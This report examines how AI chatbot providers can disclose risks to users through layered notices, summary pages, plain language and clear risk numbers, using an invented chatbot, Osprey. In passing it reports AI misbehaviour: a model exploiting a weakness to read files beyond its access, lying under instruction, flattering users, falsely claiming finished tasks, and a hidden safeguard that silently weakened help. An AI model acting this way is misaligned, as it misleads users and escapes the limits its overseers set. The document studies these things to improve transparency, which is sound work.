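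Failures are worth listing by task, subject and language, because a warning like "may be inaccurate" is too general to help users. If Osprey's references are worst in law and medicine, a law student needs to know that law is one of its weak subjects.

Some failures harm users in ways they can't easily see. A false answer can look just like a true one. Sycophancy is even harder to notice, because a chatbot's agreement feels like confirmation to someone who is wrong, and few people check an answer they were hoping for.

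Emotional dependence builds up over weeks, so no one can detect it from a single reply. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to report more loneliness and more dependence on it. A provider can tell users about this pattern as long as it doesn't present it as cause and effect, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more.

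Most users will benefit more from learning which behaviour they can change than from a list of forbidden subjects. People who want help with a bomb already expect a refusal, and everyone else will rarely get one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. For example, someone who finds ChatGPT too gentle about their writing may not know they can ask for harsh criticism.

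Technical documents often leave out data handling. Puhlfürß and colleagues found no framework or model card that explained how the system logs what users type. Yet in focus groups run by Bogucka and colleagues, one of the first things a participant wanted to know was whether a company stores people's data or trains on it, and for how long. Where the product has a setting for this, the information clearly meets the criterion that users can act on it, because they can change the setting in a few seconds.

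Safeguards include filters, parental controls and referrals to crisis lines. Listing them reassures people, sometimes too much. A parent who reads that Osprey filters sexual content will probably assume that the filter works, so the provider should also state how much gets through and where to report it.

### Intended and measured behaviour

A behaviour specification describes only how the model is intended to behave, though it is a tempting source for all of this because it is already written in sentences.

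OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave" in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It now has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts.

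If a summary page included the sentence "Our model is truthful about what it knows and what it is unsure of," it would accurately reflect the Spec but would be false whenever the model confidently invented a source.

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Spec is not a claim that its models already behave this way, and that it usually targets behaviour up to three months ahead of them. OpenAI explained that training can lag behind changes to the Spec, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation. A model that does the right thing in training may also do something else in a new setting. After the Spec was rewritten in October, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to a Reuters story relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

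Anthropic is similarly frank in warning, on the web page for its *Claude's Constitution*, that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. It promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards. It also explains that it wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. In an article featured in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany argues that if Anthropic thinks the public will find the document inaccessible, it should have made a version that suits them better. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) includes a brief summary, but this covers how Anthropic intends Claude to behave rather than how Claude behaves in practice.

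*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of how well six of its models followed its Model Spec. The test used 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Spec as it then stood. An automated grader scored each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking, the best of the six, 89%. Newer models did not always comply more often, as the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. OpenAI has since replaced these models.

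Printing "89% compliant" on a summary page would be a mistake. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often each situation arises. One prompt tests whether a bot told to write a single haiku refuses to write three, and it counts as much as any other. The prompts were simple and everyday, with no attempts to trick the model. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also scored highest, so it may have favoured its own replies, although the researchers checked the grading instructions against human judgements. A result for one behaviour that matters to users would serve them better.

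For Osprey, such a disclosure takes two sentences: "We train Osprey to correct you when you are wrong. In our tests, it went along with a wrong statement in 22 of 100 conversations." (The figure is invented.) Readers who saw only the first sentence would expect Osprey to correct them, so they would take its agreement as a sign that they were right. This would make the failure more dangerous than if the company had said nothing. With only the second sentence, readers could not tell whether the company considers the agreement a fault or good manners. OpenAI gives this as a reason for publishing the Spec, which helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

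More providers will have to choose what to tell users. Frontier developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026). Even reading a spec closely may not help a user predict what the model will do in hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a generally favourable review, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do when the decision is difficult.

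### Whether to include catastrophic risks

System cards give a lot of space to risks that individual users can't do much about, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. People disagree about whether a summary for users should mention these risks.

The case against including these findings is that they don't change what users do. Someone who learns that a company rates a catastrophic risk as "low" instead of "very low" will use the chatbot as before. Most readers also can't judge what "low" means here, and the line takes space from a fact that could prevent a mistake. It may even read as a boast that the product is almost dangerous enough to threaten the world.

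However, users also vote and choose which company to pay, and the risk of a disaster matters to both decisions even if it has nothing to do with today's question about medicines. Leaving that risk out can also mislead them. If a page headed "Risks" lists only made-up references and flattery, readers will reasonably conclude that the company knows of nothing worse.

Some of these findings also matter to ordinary users. For example, an outside tester saw Claude Fable 5.1 exploit a weakness to read files it should not have reached. That behaviour matters for catastrophic risk, but it also matters to anyone who lets an AI agent work on their own computer, who can respond by giving the agent access to one folder instead of the whole disk.

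The objection about action is decisive for the short notice but weaker for the summary page, which also serves journalists, parents and people choosing between products. A sentence or two is enough there to give the company's rating, state whether anyone outside the company checked it, and link to the evidence. The everyday version should be tested as a separate candidate, and for an agent it will often rank near the top.

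### Eight facts about Osprey

Osprey's provider has eight candidate facts and wants to keep four. It scores each fact from 0 to 2 on every question and multiplies the scores, so the maximum is 8. For "News to users", a fact gets 2 if fewer than a third of users already know it and 0 if more than two-thirds do. The facts and scores are invented.

| Candidate fact | Changes what users do | Harm | News to users | Total |
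|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes up books and articles | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| It may agree with you when you are wrong | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| It makes twice as many errors in Welsh as in English | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The company trains on your chats unless you switch this off | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Some heavy users come to depend on it for company | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| It is good at summarising text you paste in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
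| It will not help anyone make a weapon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The company rates the risk of catastrophic misuse as low | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The provider keeps the top four. The line about made-up references easily makes the list because the harm is common and the remedy is simple. The line about Welsh matters only to people who use the language, so Osprey could show it only when someone writes in it.

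The score for sycophancy is the most open to dispute. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, a notice in almost the same words did not reliably weaken the chatbot's influence. That result could justify a 0 for action, which would remove the fact from the list. The provider gives it 1 because the notice in the experiment described the problem without suggesting a remedy, and Osprey's version will add one: "Ask it for the best case against your view." The provider won't know whether this works until it tries the notice on real users. If their behaviour doesn't change, the score should fall to 0.

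The summary page leaves out emotional dependence because most people use Osprey for a few minutes at a time. The same fact might score 8 for people who talk to it for hours every day, and the provider can show it to them during a long session. The summary page includes Osprey's strength in summarising, to show people where it is useful, and its catastrophic risk rating, because a page about risks would mislead without that rating. The refusal to help with weapons stays in the full report, along with the results of testing ways to get around it.

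## Arranging the information in layers

Osprey's provider has chosen six facts for its summary page, and the short notice has room for one or two of them. The provider now has to write three texts about the same system, knowing that most people will see only one. The notice must not give a false idea of Osprey to people who read nothing else, and the longer texts should add detail without unpleasant surprises.

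### Building from the bottom up

Users read the notice first, but it is safer for the provider to write the full report first, because it holds the test results. The provider can then condense the report into the summary page, and the summary page into the notice. A provider that starts with a catchy notice may be tempted to look for results that support it.

As with the made-up references earlier, the notice gives a warning and a remedy for each fact, the summary page gives rates, and the full report gives the evidence. Links should connect the three accounts and lead to the relevant passage, because a reader sent to the cover of a 200-page PDF still has to search for it. The report's headings should also include the notice's wording alongside the technical term. If the notice warns that Osprey "may agree with you when you are wrong" and the report only calls this "sycophancy", someone who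 searches the report for "agree" may find nothing.

The most important rule is that an upper layer may leave things out, but even if every statement in it is true, it must not give an impression that a lower layer contradicts. Suppose the summary page states that Osprey works in 40 languages (an invented figure). A Welsh speaker would take this to mean that it works about as well in Welsh as in English, but the full report shows twice as many errors in Welsh. The provider could fix this without printing results for all 40 languages by writing, "Osprey works in 40 languages but makes more mistakes in some, including Welsh."

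To apply the rule, the writer can note what a reasonable reader would conclude from the upper layer, then search the lower layer for anything that would change that reader's mind. The writer can also check the summary page for important facts that the full report lacks, which would mean that one of the two is wrong or incomplete.

### Detail on request

Layers make sense only if people are better off getting the detail in stages than all at once. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied this with the E-meter, a program that uses a person's writing to estimate how positive or negative they feel.

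The E-meter used a very simple model. It gave positive or negative weights to 600 words and added up the weights of those that appeared in the text. The weights came from 6,249 short entries about daily life, written by 164 people who also rated their own moods. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's estimates were off by about 16 points on average.

Springer and Whittaker built two versions around this model. One showed only a gauge that moved as the user typed. The other also coloured each word according to its weight, so they could see where the rating came from.

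The first study had 74 participants, after 26 of the 100 people recruited online were excluded because of their answers to open-ended questions. Participants first watched animations of both versions running on Latin filler text and predicted how accurate each would be. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, giving it an average score of 4.57 against 4.24 for the other. Then they used both versions, half of them starting with each, to write at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Afterwards they were evenly split, with 37 preferring each version, and they trusted the two about equally.

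Thirteen people explained that they found the colours distracting, although a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload. Others lost confidence when they saw mistakes. For example, the program marked the word "isolated" as unimportant when one participant had used it to express their most negative thought. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge thought it took their writing as a whole into account, although both versions only added up single words.

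In the second study, researchers interviewed 12 students, who thought aloud while using the program. Six saw the coloured words as they typed, and the other six saw them only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. The word "I" puzzled them because the program treated it as slightly negative. This fits research linking heavy use of "I" to low mood, but it looked like a mistake. Four thought the colours contradicted the gauge. Some had assumed that the rating was a simple ratio of good words to bad ones, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. One student asked whether pressing the button again would show a further explanation, and was annoyed to hear that it wouldn't.

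Springer and Whittaker concluded that a system should give details when the user asks for them. In their proposed design, the E-meter first shows only its rating. Pressing a button brings up a sentence on how the meter works. A second press shows the handful of words that most affected the rating, and further presses show the remaining words and a description of the model and its data. Software designers call this progressive disclosure and have long used it to hide advanced controls from beginners. The proposal is plausible, but neither study tested it, and the second study had usable recordings of only ten people.

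The most useful finding for a chatbot provider is that people who had only watched a demonstration of the program misjudged what they would think of it after using it. A provider that tests a summary page by showing users two mock-ups and asking which they prefer could be misled in the same way.

The rest is harder to apply to chatbots. The E-meter's users knew their own moods, so they could tell immediately when it was wrong, but someone asking a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually can't tell if the answer is wrong. The coloured words also showed exactly how the program reached its rating, and nobody can colour the words of a chatbot's answer to show as accurately how it was produced. Mistakes had no consequences for the participants, a limit that Springer and Whittaker acknowledge. The most important difference is that the E-meter explained single ratings, while a disclosure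 describes how a system tends to behave.

They suggest that users may benefit from simple feedback at first that hides possible errors, because it helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. That may be fine for a mood gauge, but it would do harm in a chatbot's disclosure, whose whole purpose is to tell people about errors. Without that information, users may overestimate the chatbot, as people did when they believed the plain gauge understood their writing. A provider can hold back the details of a failure until someone asks, but it should disclose the failure itself without being asked.

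### Three designs with two layers

Crisan and colleagues worked on model cards, which are closer to the documents that AI companies publish. After interviewing the ten experts whose complaints about these cards appear earlier, they built an interactive card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. It opened with a bulleted summary of the most important information, and readers could expand each part for technical detail. They could also enter their own sentences, see how the model classified them and dispute the result. Warnings flagged information that might be unreliable, such as a score based on very few examples.

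Of 20 analysts with no formal training in machine learning, 18 found the layered card easier to read and understand than the standard card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four felt that the text, pictures and options were too much.

These encouraging numbers can't be credited to the layers alone, because the interactive card also had plainer language, a new layout and examples to play with, and 15 people singled out the examples as helpful. Everyone saw the standard card first and then a demonstration of the new one, which may have favoured the new card. The interviews recorded what people thought of the cards but not whether they drew the right conclusions from them.

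A figure and any condition that could overturn it belong in the same layer. In the expert interviews, one expert thought the model did well for a particular group of people, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples the score was based on. A summary page that gives the figure but leaves the condition to the full report will mislead most of its readers.

In *Ask the Experts* (2020), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues designed a privacy and security label for connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers, and worked out a rule for deciding what goes in the top layer. They asked 22 specialists, over three rounds, what buyers should know, and sorted the answers by how much each one conveys about risk. The most informative answers went on a label for the box, and the rest went on a web page that buyers reach by scanning a code. They also interviewed 15 people who had bought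 such devices. In a follow-up survey of 1,371 people in 2021, entries meant to signal a higher risk generally did so, although people weren't always less willing to buy the riskier device.

Sorting by risk has an advantage over sorting by popularity, because it can put a fact on the box that buyers would never have thought to ask about. But the result depends on which specialists do the sorting, and a group of security experts would probably not have thought of flattery.

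Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, uses two layers in a working AI service. Huijts and Suilen (2025), in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*, describe a six-month pilot in which 300 students and staff could choose between models from several companies. When someone first selects a model that carries particular risks, a window blocks the conversation until they tick a separate box for each risk, with no button to accept everything at once. For one Claude model, the boxes cover where the data goes, how little the provider discloses about training data, the likelihood of made-up answers, and cost. People who decline return to the list and can pick another model.

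Users can open a twelve-part model card from the window with one click. Fontys bases the card on the list of requirements by Puhlfürß and colleagues. It also includes information that a provider has little reason to publish, such as which rival models could do the same job. The example card takes up about ten pages. As the deployer, Fontys condenses provider documents, privacy policies and outside research once for all its users, so they don't have to read the sources themselves.

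People see the notice while they are still choosing, so they can act on it immediately. Huijts and Suilen describe the recorded ticks as evidence of informed consent, but a tick proves only that someone clicked. They accept that information alone does not guarantee better decisions, and they plan to test whether their design leads to better ones. So far, the pilot shows that a university can run such a system and that people will tolerate it.

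### What the large providers publish

Anthropic's full reports are long. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has 212 pages, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319, and the September card for their 5.1 versions has 212. At a guess of 300 words a page, an ordinary reader would need more than four hours to read 212 pages. Even Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that he has covered so many of these cards that he now concentrates on what is new.

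OpenAI's cards are much shorter, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, calls this "stingy" after reading Anthropic's. He has a point, because researchers can't recover a result that the company left out, and ordinary users can skip the extra pages at the bottom as long as there is a good summary on top.

Anthropic's summary page is its Transparency Hub, which has an entry for each Claude model. The table compares the entry for Claude Fable 5.1, as of 2 October 2026, with the system card it summarises.

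| Field | In the hub entry | In the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | "A leading model for coding and knowledge work" | One model in two versions with different safeguards |
| Capabilities | A pointer to section 8 of the card | About 40 pages of scores |
| Acceptable uses | A mention of the usage policy | Also warns that cybersecurity filters will block some harmless requests |
| Release date | September 2026 | Also gives the date its knowledge ends, June 2026 |
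| Inputs and outputs | Text and images in, text and diagrams out | Also states that quality varies by language |
| Training data | Includes user data | No user data in the list |
| Self-harm conversations | Improvements and weaknesses | The tests and results in more detail |
| Honesty | Better than earlier models in an automated audit | Also worse than recent models under pressure |
| Catastrophic risk from unintended behaviour | Low, raised from very low | The same, with the reasoning |

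The entry is strongest on self-harm and catastrophic risk. In it, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, even while discouraging it, and that new instructions in the Claude app only partly fixed this. The entry also includes the change in the company's risk rating, which Anthropic could easily have cut to save space.

The capabilities field wastes space on the summary page, because readers still have to open the card to learn what the model is good at. Leaving out information about languages is worse, since one short sentence would have covered it.

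The two accounts of training data are hard to reconcile. In the card, Anthropic lists public information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. In the hub, it adds user data. Someone who read only the card, the longer and more authoritative document, would conclude that Anthropic had not trained the model on user data. The hub's later entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is clearer than either account. There, Anthropic explains that user data may come from feedback, bug reports or users who have explicitly allowed its use.

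Condensing can also leave behind passages that refer to text that was cut. A paragraph in the Fable 5.1 entry begins "Across both scenarios", although no scenarios have been described, and then gives results for the previous model. A specialist could probably guess what happened, but an ordinary reader would be lost.

The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is far better written, and providers could follow its example. It explains each test in everyday words, gives the result with its exceptions, and cites the matching section number in the card. On misleading behaviour, for example, Anthropic says it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model look for eight problems, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor on seven of them and similarly on the eighth, dodging sensitive political or social questions.

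This layer is also consistent with the one above it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), says the model matches or improves on its predecessor on "most measures of alignment". The word "most" implies exceptions, and the hub lists some of them.

Users still can't learn from the Sonnet entry how often the model flatters them. They learn that it does so less than the previous model, which helps only if they know how often that one did. Anthropic warns that its scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they include sessions in which the behaviour was unlikely to come up.

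Comparing models is also difficult, because each entry covers a different selection of tests. The Sonnet 5.5 entry covers political balance and honesty, while the Claude Haiku 5.5 entry covers elections and the safety of AI agents. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 discloses that the model, working as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. The hub's Opus 5.5 entry doesn't mention this. The figure for coding requests, 81.0%, is in the Haiku 5.5 entry, next to Haiku's 84.3%, where few people interested in Opus would look. Higher up, the opening safety paragraph of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports record scores on the company's behavioural audit and adds that the model "still has limits", without naming one.

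OpenAI instead organised its Safety Evaluations Hub, which opened in May 2025, by type of test, such as harmful content, attempts to get round safeguards, and made-up facts. It put the scores of several models side by side, which is better for comparing one OpenAI model with another. But readers had to work out what a difference of a few points meant for them, and OpenAI's practical advice about false answers was on a separate help page.

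Google relies on model cards of a few pages, which are short enough to serve as summary pages, but it writes them mostly for developers. Its six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in April 2025, weeks after people could use the model. With Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google published a separate report on the most serious risks, which gave specialists a deeper layer but added nothing for ordinary users.

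### A buried limit and a reassuring summary

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model had a safeguard that made it less helpful to people developing advanced language models, for instance when they asked about training systems or chip design. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card and wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". A developer who triggered the safeguard would get weaker help without being told, and could spend days looking for the fault in their own work.

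Willison drew attention to the passage the next day under the headline "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know", crediting Jonathon Ready with finding it. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with one that passes such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic explained in the revised card that the safeguard no longer differed in kind from the model's other safeguards, which users could see.

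The bottom layer partly worked, since outsiders found an unwelcome fact within a day and the company changed course within two. But the affected users had to rely on a stranger reading the right page. Anthropic added the safeguard to avoid speeding up competitors willing to break its terms. There are good reasons to hide how a filter works from people who want to evade it, but they don't justify hiding that the filter has acted. A line such as "We limit help with this kind of work, so this answer may be incomplete" would have revealed very little.

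The second failure is less dramatic and probably more common. Anthropic reports in the hub entry for Fable 5.1 that its automated audit found the model "somewhat more honest" than earlier ones and less prone to making things up. In the system card, it reports that the model is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". Both statements can be true because they come from different tests. The audit covers behaviour across many simulated situations, while the other test, MASK, checks whether a model will assert something it believes to be false when a user or its instructions push it to.

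Someone who read only the hub would conclude that honesty had improved in every respect, which the card contradicts. The missing result matters most to people who use Claude through another company's product, because that company writes the standing instructions. The model gave in mainly when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless, so the finding is not alarming in itself, but customers of a shop's chatbot might disagree with that judgement.

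One more sentence would have fixed the summary: "However, it was more willing than recent models to say something false when instructed to." Anthropic did include this kind of result a few weeks later in the Sonnet 5.5 entry, reporting in a separate item on honesty under pressure that the model did worse than its predecessor.

### One fact at three depths

Osprey's provider can now write up its most disputed fact, that the chatbot may agree with people who are wrong. All the figures in these texts are invented. The short notice reads:

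> Osprey may agree with you even when you are wrong. Ask it for the best case against your view. **How often does this happen?**

The question at the end links directly to this paragraph on the summary page:

> **Osprey can agree too easily.** We train Osprey to correct you when you are wrong. In our tests, it went along with a wrong statement in 22 of 100 conversations. It gave in more often when people insisted: 32 times in 100 if they repeated the statement, compared with 12 in 100 if they made it once. So if Osprey agrees with you, don't take that as proof that you are right. Ask for the best case against your view, and check anything important somewhere else. We ran these tests in English only. **See the full results in section 6.2.**

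The entry in the full report is for readers who want to check those numbers:

> **6.2 Agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy)**
>
> We tested Osprey 3.1, with its standard instructions and without web search, in 1,000 simulated English conversations about health, law, history and everyday facts. In each, the simulated user made one false statement, either once (500 conversations) or repeatedly (the other 500). We counted a failure if Osprey's last reply accepted the statement or built on it without correcting it. Osprey failed in 60 of the 500 single-statement conversations (12%) and 160 of the 500 with repetition (32%), a combined rate of 22% (95% confidence interval 19% to 25%). Osprey 3.0 failed 30% of the time on the same test. An AI model graded all the replies, and two people checked 200 of them and agreed with the model on 184. We chose the equal split between single and repeated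 statements, so 22% is not an estimate of how often this happens in real use. Simulated users may also be easier or harder to contradict than real people. We have not yet tested whether asking for the opposing case protects users from mistakes.

The notice has no number because the advice would be the same at 12% or 32%. The summary page needs both rates so that readers can see that the risk goes up when they argue. The confidence interval and the grading check belong in the full report because neither would change what an ordinary user does.

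The marketing team might prefer a friendlier summary, such as "Osprey corrects most mistakes, and our latest version is better than ever." This would be accurate but misleading. Osprey corrected the user in 78% of the conversations, and its failure rate fell from 30% to 22%. But readers would reasonably take Osprey's agreement as a good sign that they are right, even though it gives in about a third of the time when a user insists on a false belief.

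## Writing in plain language and testing understanding

The people who wrote Osprey's summary page already know what it means, so they can't tell by rereading it whether a stranger would understand it. The sample paragraph on agreeing too easily avoids technical terms, but it gives three failure rates in two sentences, and a reader could easily confuse the rates. Good rules for words and numbers prevent some of these problems, but the provider has to watch people use the page to find the rest.

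### What counts as plain language

The international standard, ISO's *Plain language* (ISO 24495-1, 2023), defines plain language by a text's effect on readers, whereas advice on the subject usually concerns the text itself, such as using short words and sentences and avoiding jargon. According to the Government of Canada's *The ISO plain language standard*, a text is in plain language if its intended readers can easily find the information they need, understand it and act on it. The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* adds a fourth principle, relevance, which depends on the choice of facts.

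A text can fail on any one of these. One Osprey user may never find the paragraph on made-up references. Another may find "sycophancy: 22%" and not understand it. "Use Osprey responsibly" is easy to find and understand but too vague to act on.

Because the definition refers to intended readers, the same sentence can be plain for a software developer and hard to understand for a parent. The provider therefore has to decide who the readers are before testing. The contents list of ISO's *Plain language* includes the usual advice to choose familiar words and write concise sentences. It also covers evaluating the document during development, then with readers, and continuing to check how readers use it.

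### Readability formulas

Testing with readers takes time, so many organisations rely on a formula instead. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues worked out for the US Navy in 1975 from how well 531 sailors understood passages of text:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a score of 8 means that a typical 13-year-old should be able to read the text.

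OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes the sentence "Both models deliver better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens ..." It has 22 words and 35 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 22 + 11.8 × (35 ÷ 22) − 15.59, or 11.8. Splitting it into two sentences after "tokens" and dropping "so" would lower the grade to 7.6.

That is a drop of four school years, but readers who didn't know what an output token was still wouldn't know. An output token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that AI companies use to measure how much a model writes. The formula counts "tokens" as an easy word because it has two syllables, like "apples". It would also give the same grade if the words were in random order.

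OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that "Astra is our most aligned model". This sentence scores between 4 and 5 on the Flesch-Kincaid grade scale, the level of a ten-year-old. But "aligned" has a special meaning in AI, roughly that a system does what people want, and most adults would have to guess at it. The formula can also overstate difficulty. ChatGPT's seven-word notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", scores 9.4, mainly because "ChatGPT" has four syllables.

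Readability formulas are still useful for finding overlong sentences in a page of several hundred words. A bad score is a reason to recheck the text, but a good score doesn't show whether people understand it.

### Putting risks into numbers

People interpret words like "rarely" very differently, and often far from what the writer meant, so saying that Osprey "rarely" makes up references may give users the wrong idea of how often it does. In 2004 Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry reported a study of 120 patients who took statins, which lower cholesterol. The researchers told them about a side effect using either a word from EU guidance or a percentage. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put the chance at 34% on average, while those who saw the actual figure, 2.5%, put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18% with the word and 2% with the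 actual figure, 0.04%. Patients who saw the numbers still overestimated the risk, but by much less.

Counts are often easier to understand than percentages. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which people who struggle with numbers understood risks better in the form "3 out of 10" than "30%". A writer who uses a count also has to name what is being counted. "Osprey has a 6% error rate" could mean that 6% of answers, references or users are affected, so "6 in 100 references lead to nothing real" is clearer. Using 100 as the denominator throughout also helps, because "1 in 17" and "1 in 100" are hard to compare at a glance.

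The writer also has to tell readers what to compare a number with. In the invented tests, Osprey's rate of agreeing with wrong statements fell from 30 in 100 to 22 in 100. "27% less likely to agree when you're wrong" is correct, but it leaves out how often the problem still occurs. "22 times in 100, down from 30 in the last version" includes that and is only slightly longer.

Readers may take a reported rate of 0% to mean that something never happens. For example, OpenAI reports that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for an earlier model without its production safeguards. A summary page should also give the number of attempts, because if a model does something in none of 100 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. With none in 1,000 attempts, the limit would be about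 3 in 1,000.

The best evidence that a table of such numbers can help comes from medicine. In 2009 the American doctors Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of a "drug facts box", a table showing what happens to people with and without a drug. The control groups read two real magazine advertisements, including the page of small print. The other groups read the same advertisements with the box in place of the small print.

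One trial, with 231 people, compared two heartburn drugs. Of those who saw the box, 70% recognised that one drug was much more effective, compared with 8% of the control group. When asked which they would take if both were free, 68% of the box group chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the control group. The other trial, with 219 people, covered drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes. There, 72% of the box group correctly worked out how much a statin lowered the risk, compared with 9% of the control group. Most of the control group overestimated the benefit, 65% of them by a factor of ten or more.

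These effects are very large, though the small print was easy to improve on. The box also gave the drugs' benefits in figures that people could use directly, so the trials are stronger evidence for giving clear numbers than for using one particular layout. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers tested boxes for only four drugs.

A box for Osprey could have one column for web search off and one for web search on. The first would show 6 fake references per 100 and, below that, an average wait of 4 seconds. The second would show 1 fake reference per 100 and an average wait of 15 seconds. (All four figures are invented.) Users could then see that web search reduces fake references but makes them wait longer.

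### What a 59% hallucination rate means

A correct number can still mislead readers. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting. In AI, a "hallucination" is a false answer that the model presents as fact, so a newcomer would probably conclude that 59 of every 100 answers from OpenAI's best model are false.

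The definition is on the page for the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm sorts each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. To get the hallucination rate, it leaves out the correct answers and divides the incorrect ones by everything else. The 59% is therefore the share of questions the model couldn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer anyway. Anyone who also knows the model's accuracy, the share of all questions it answered correctly, can convert the rate into something more useful:

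Wrong answers per 100 questions = hallucination rate × (100 − correct answers per 100)

In the text of its article, Artificial Analysis gives Astra's accuracy only as a rank, second to Claude Fable 5.2, but other models' results place it between about 65% and 79%. Fable 5.2 got 79% right at its best setting, so Astra can't have done better. The lower limit is the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, which Astra must have at least matched to rank second. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Opus 5.5 a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones per 100 questions (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Together, these figures imply an accuracy of about 65%. Of the remaining 35 questions in 100, Opus 5.5 answered half, or about 17, incorrectly, and 65 minus 17 is 48.

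Astra ranks above Opus 5.5, so its accuracy is between about 65% and 79%. At 65%, it would get about 21 questions in 100 wrong (0.59 × 35). At 79%, it would get about 12 wrong (0.59 × 21). The table adds three models for which the published figures give a complete answer.

| Model and setting | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
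| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | 65 to 79 | 12 to 21 | 9 to 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

A plain description of Astra's results would be: "On a hard test of specialist facts, GPT-6.2 Astra got between 12 and 21 of every 100 questions wrong. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 6 times in 10." OpenAI could replace the range with one number. The equivalent for Gemini would be: "On the same test, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 5 of every 100 questions wrong and 58 right, and gave no full answer to the other 37."

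Astra gives roughly two and a half to four and a half times as many wrong answers per 100 questions as Carbon, although the rates alone make it look more than five times as bad. It also gives more right answers. Someone checking whether two medicines are safe together should probably prefer Carbon, which more often declines to answer instead of guessing. Astra is the better choice for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess does no harm.

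A user who is looking at an answer may also want to know how often the model is wrong when it does answer. If partly correct answers are left aside, between 14 and 24 of every 100 answers Astra gave were wrong, compared with about 7 for Carbon. All of these figures describe the same test results, so a disclosure has to state whether it is counting questions or answers.

None of these figures describes everyday use. The original test had 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Artificial Analysis later removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores although the models hadn't changed. Most people ask easier questions. Suppose Astra could correctly answer 95 of 100 everyday questions and still guessed on 59% of the rest. It would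 get only about 3 in 100 wrong. The 95 is invented, but the example shows how much the number of wrong answers depends on the difficulty of the questions.

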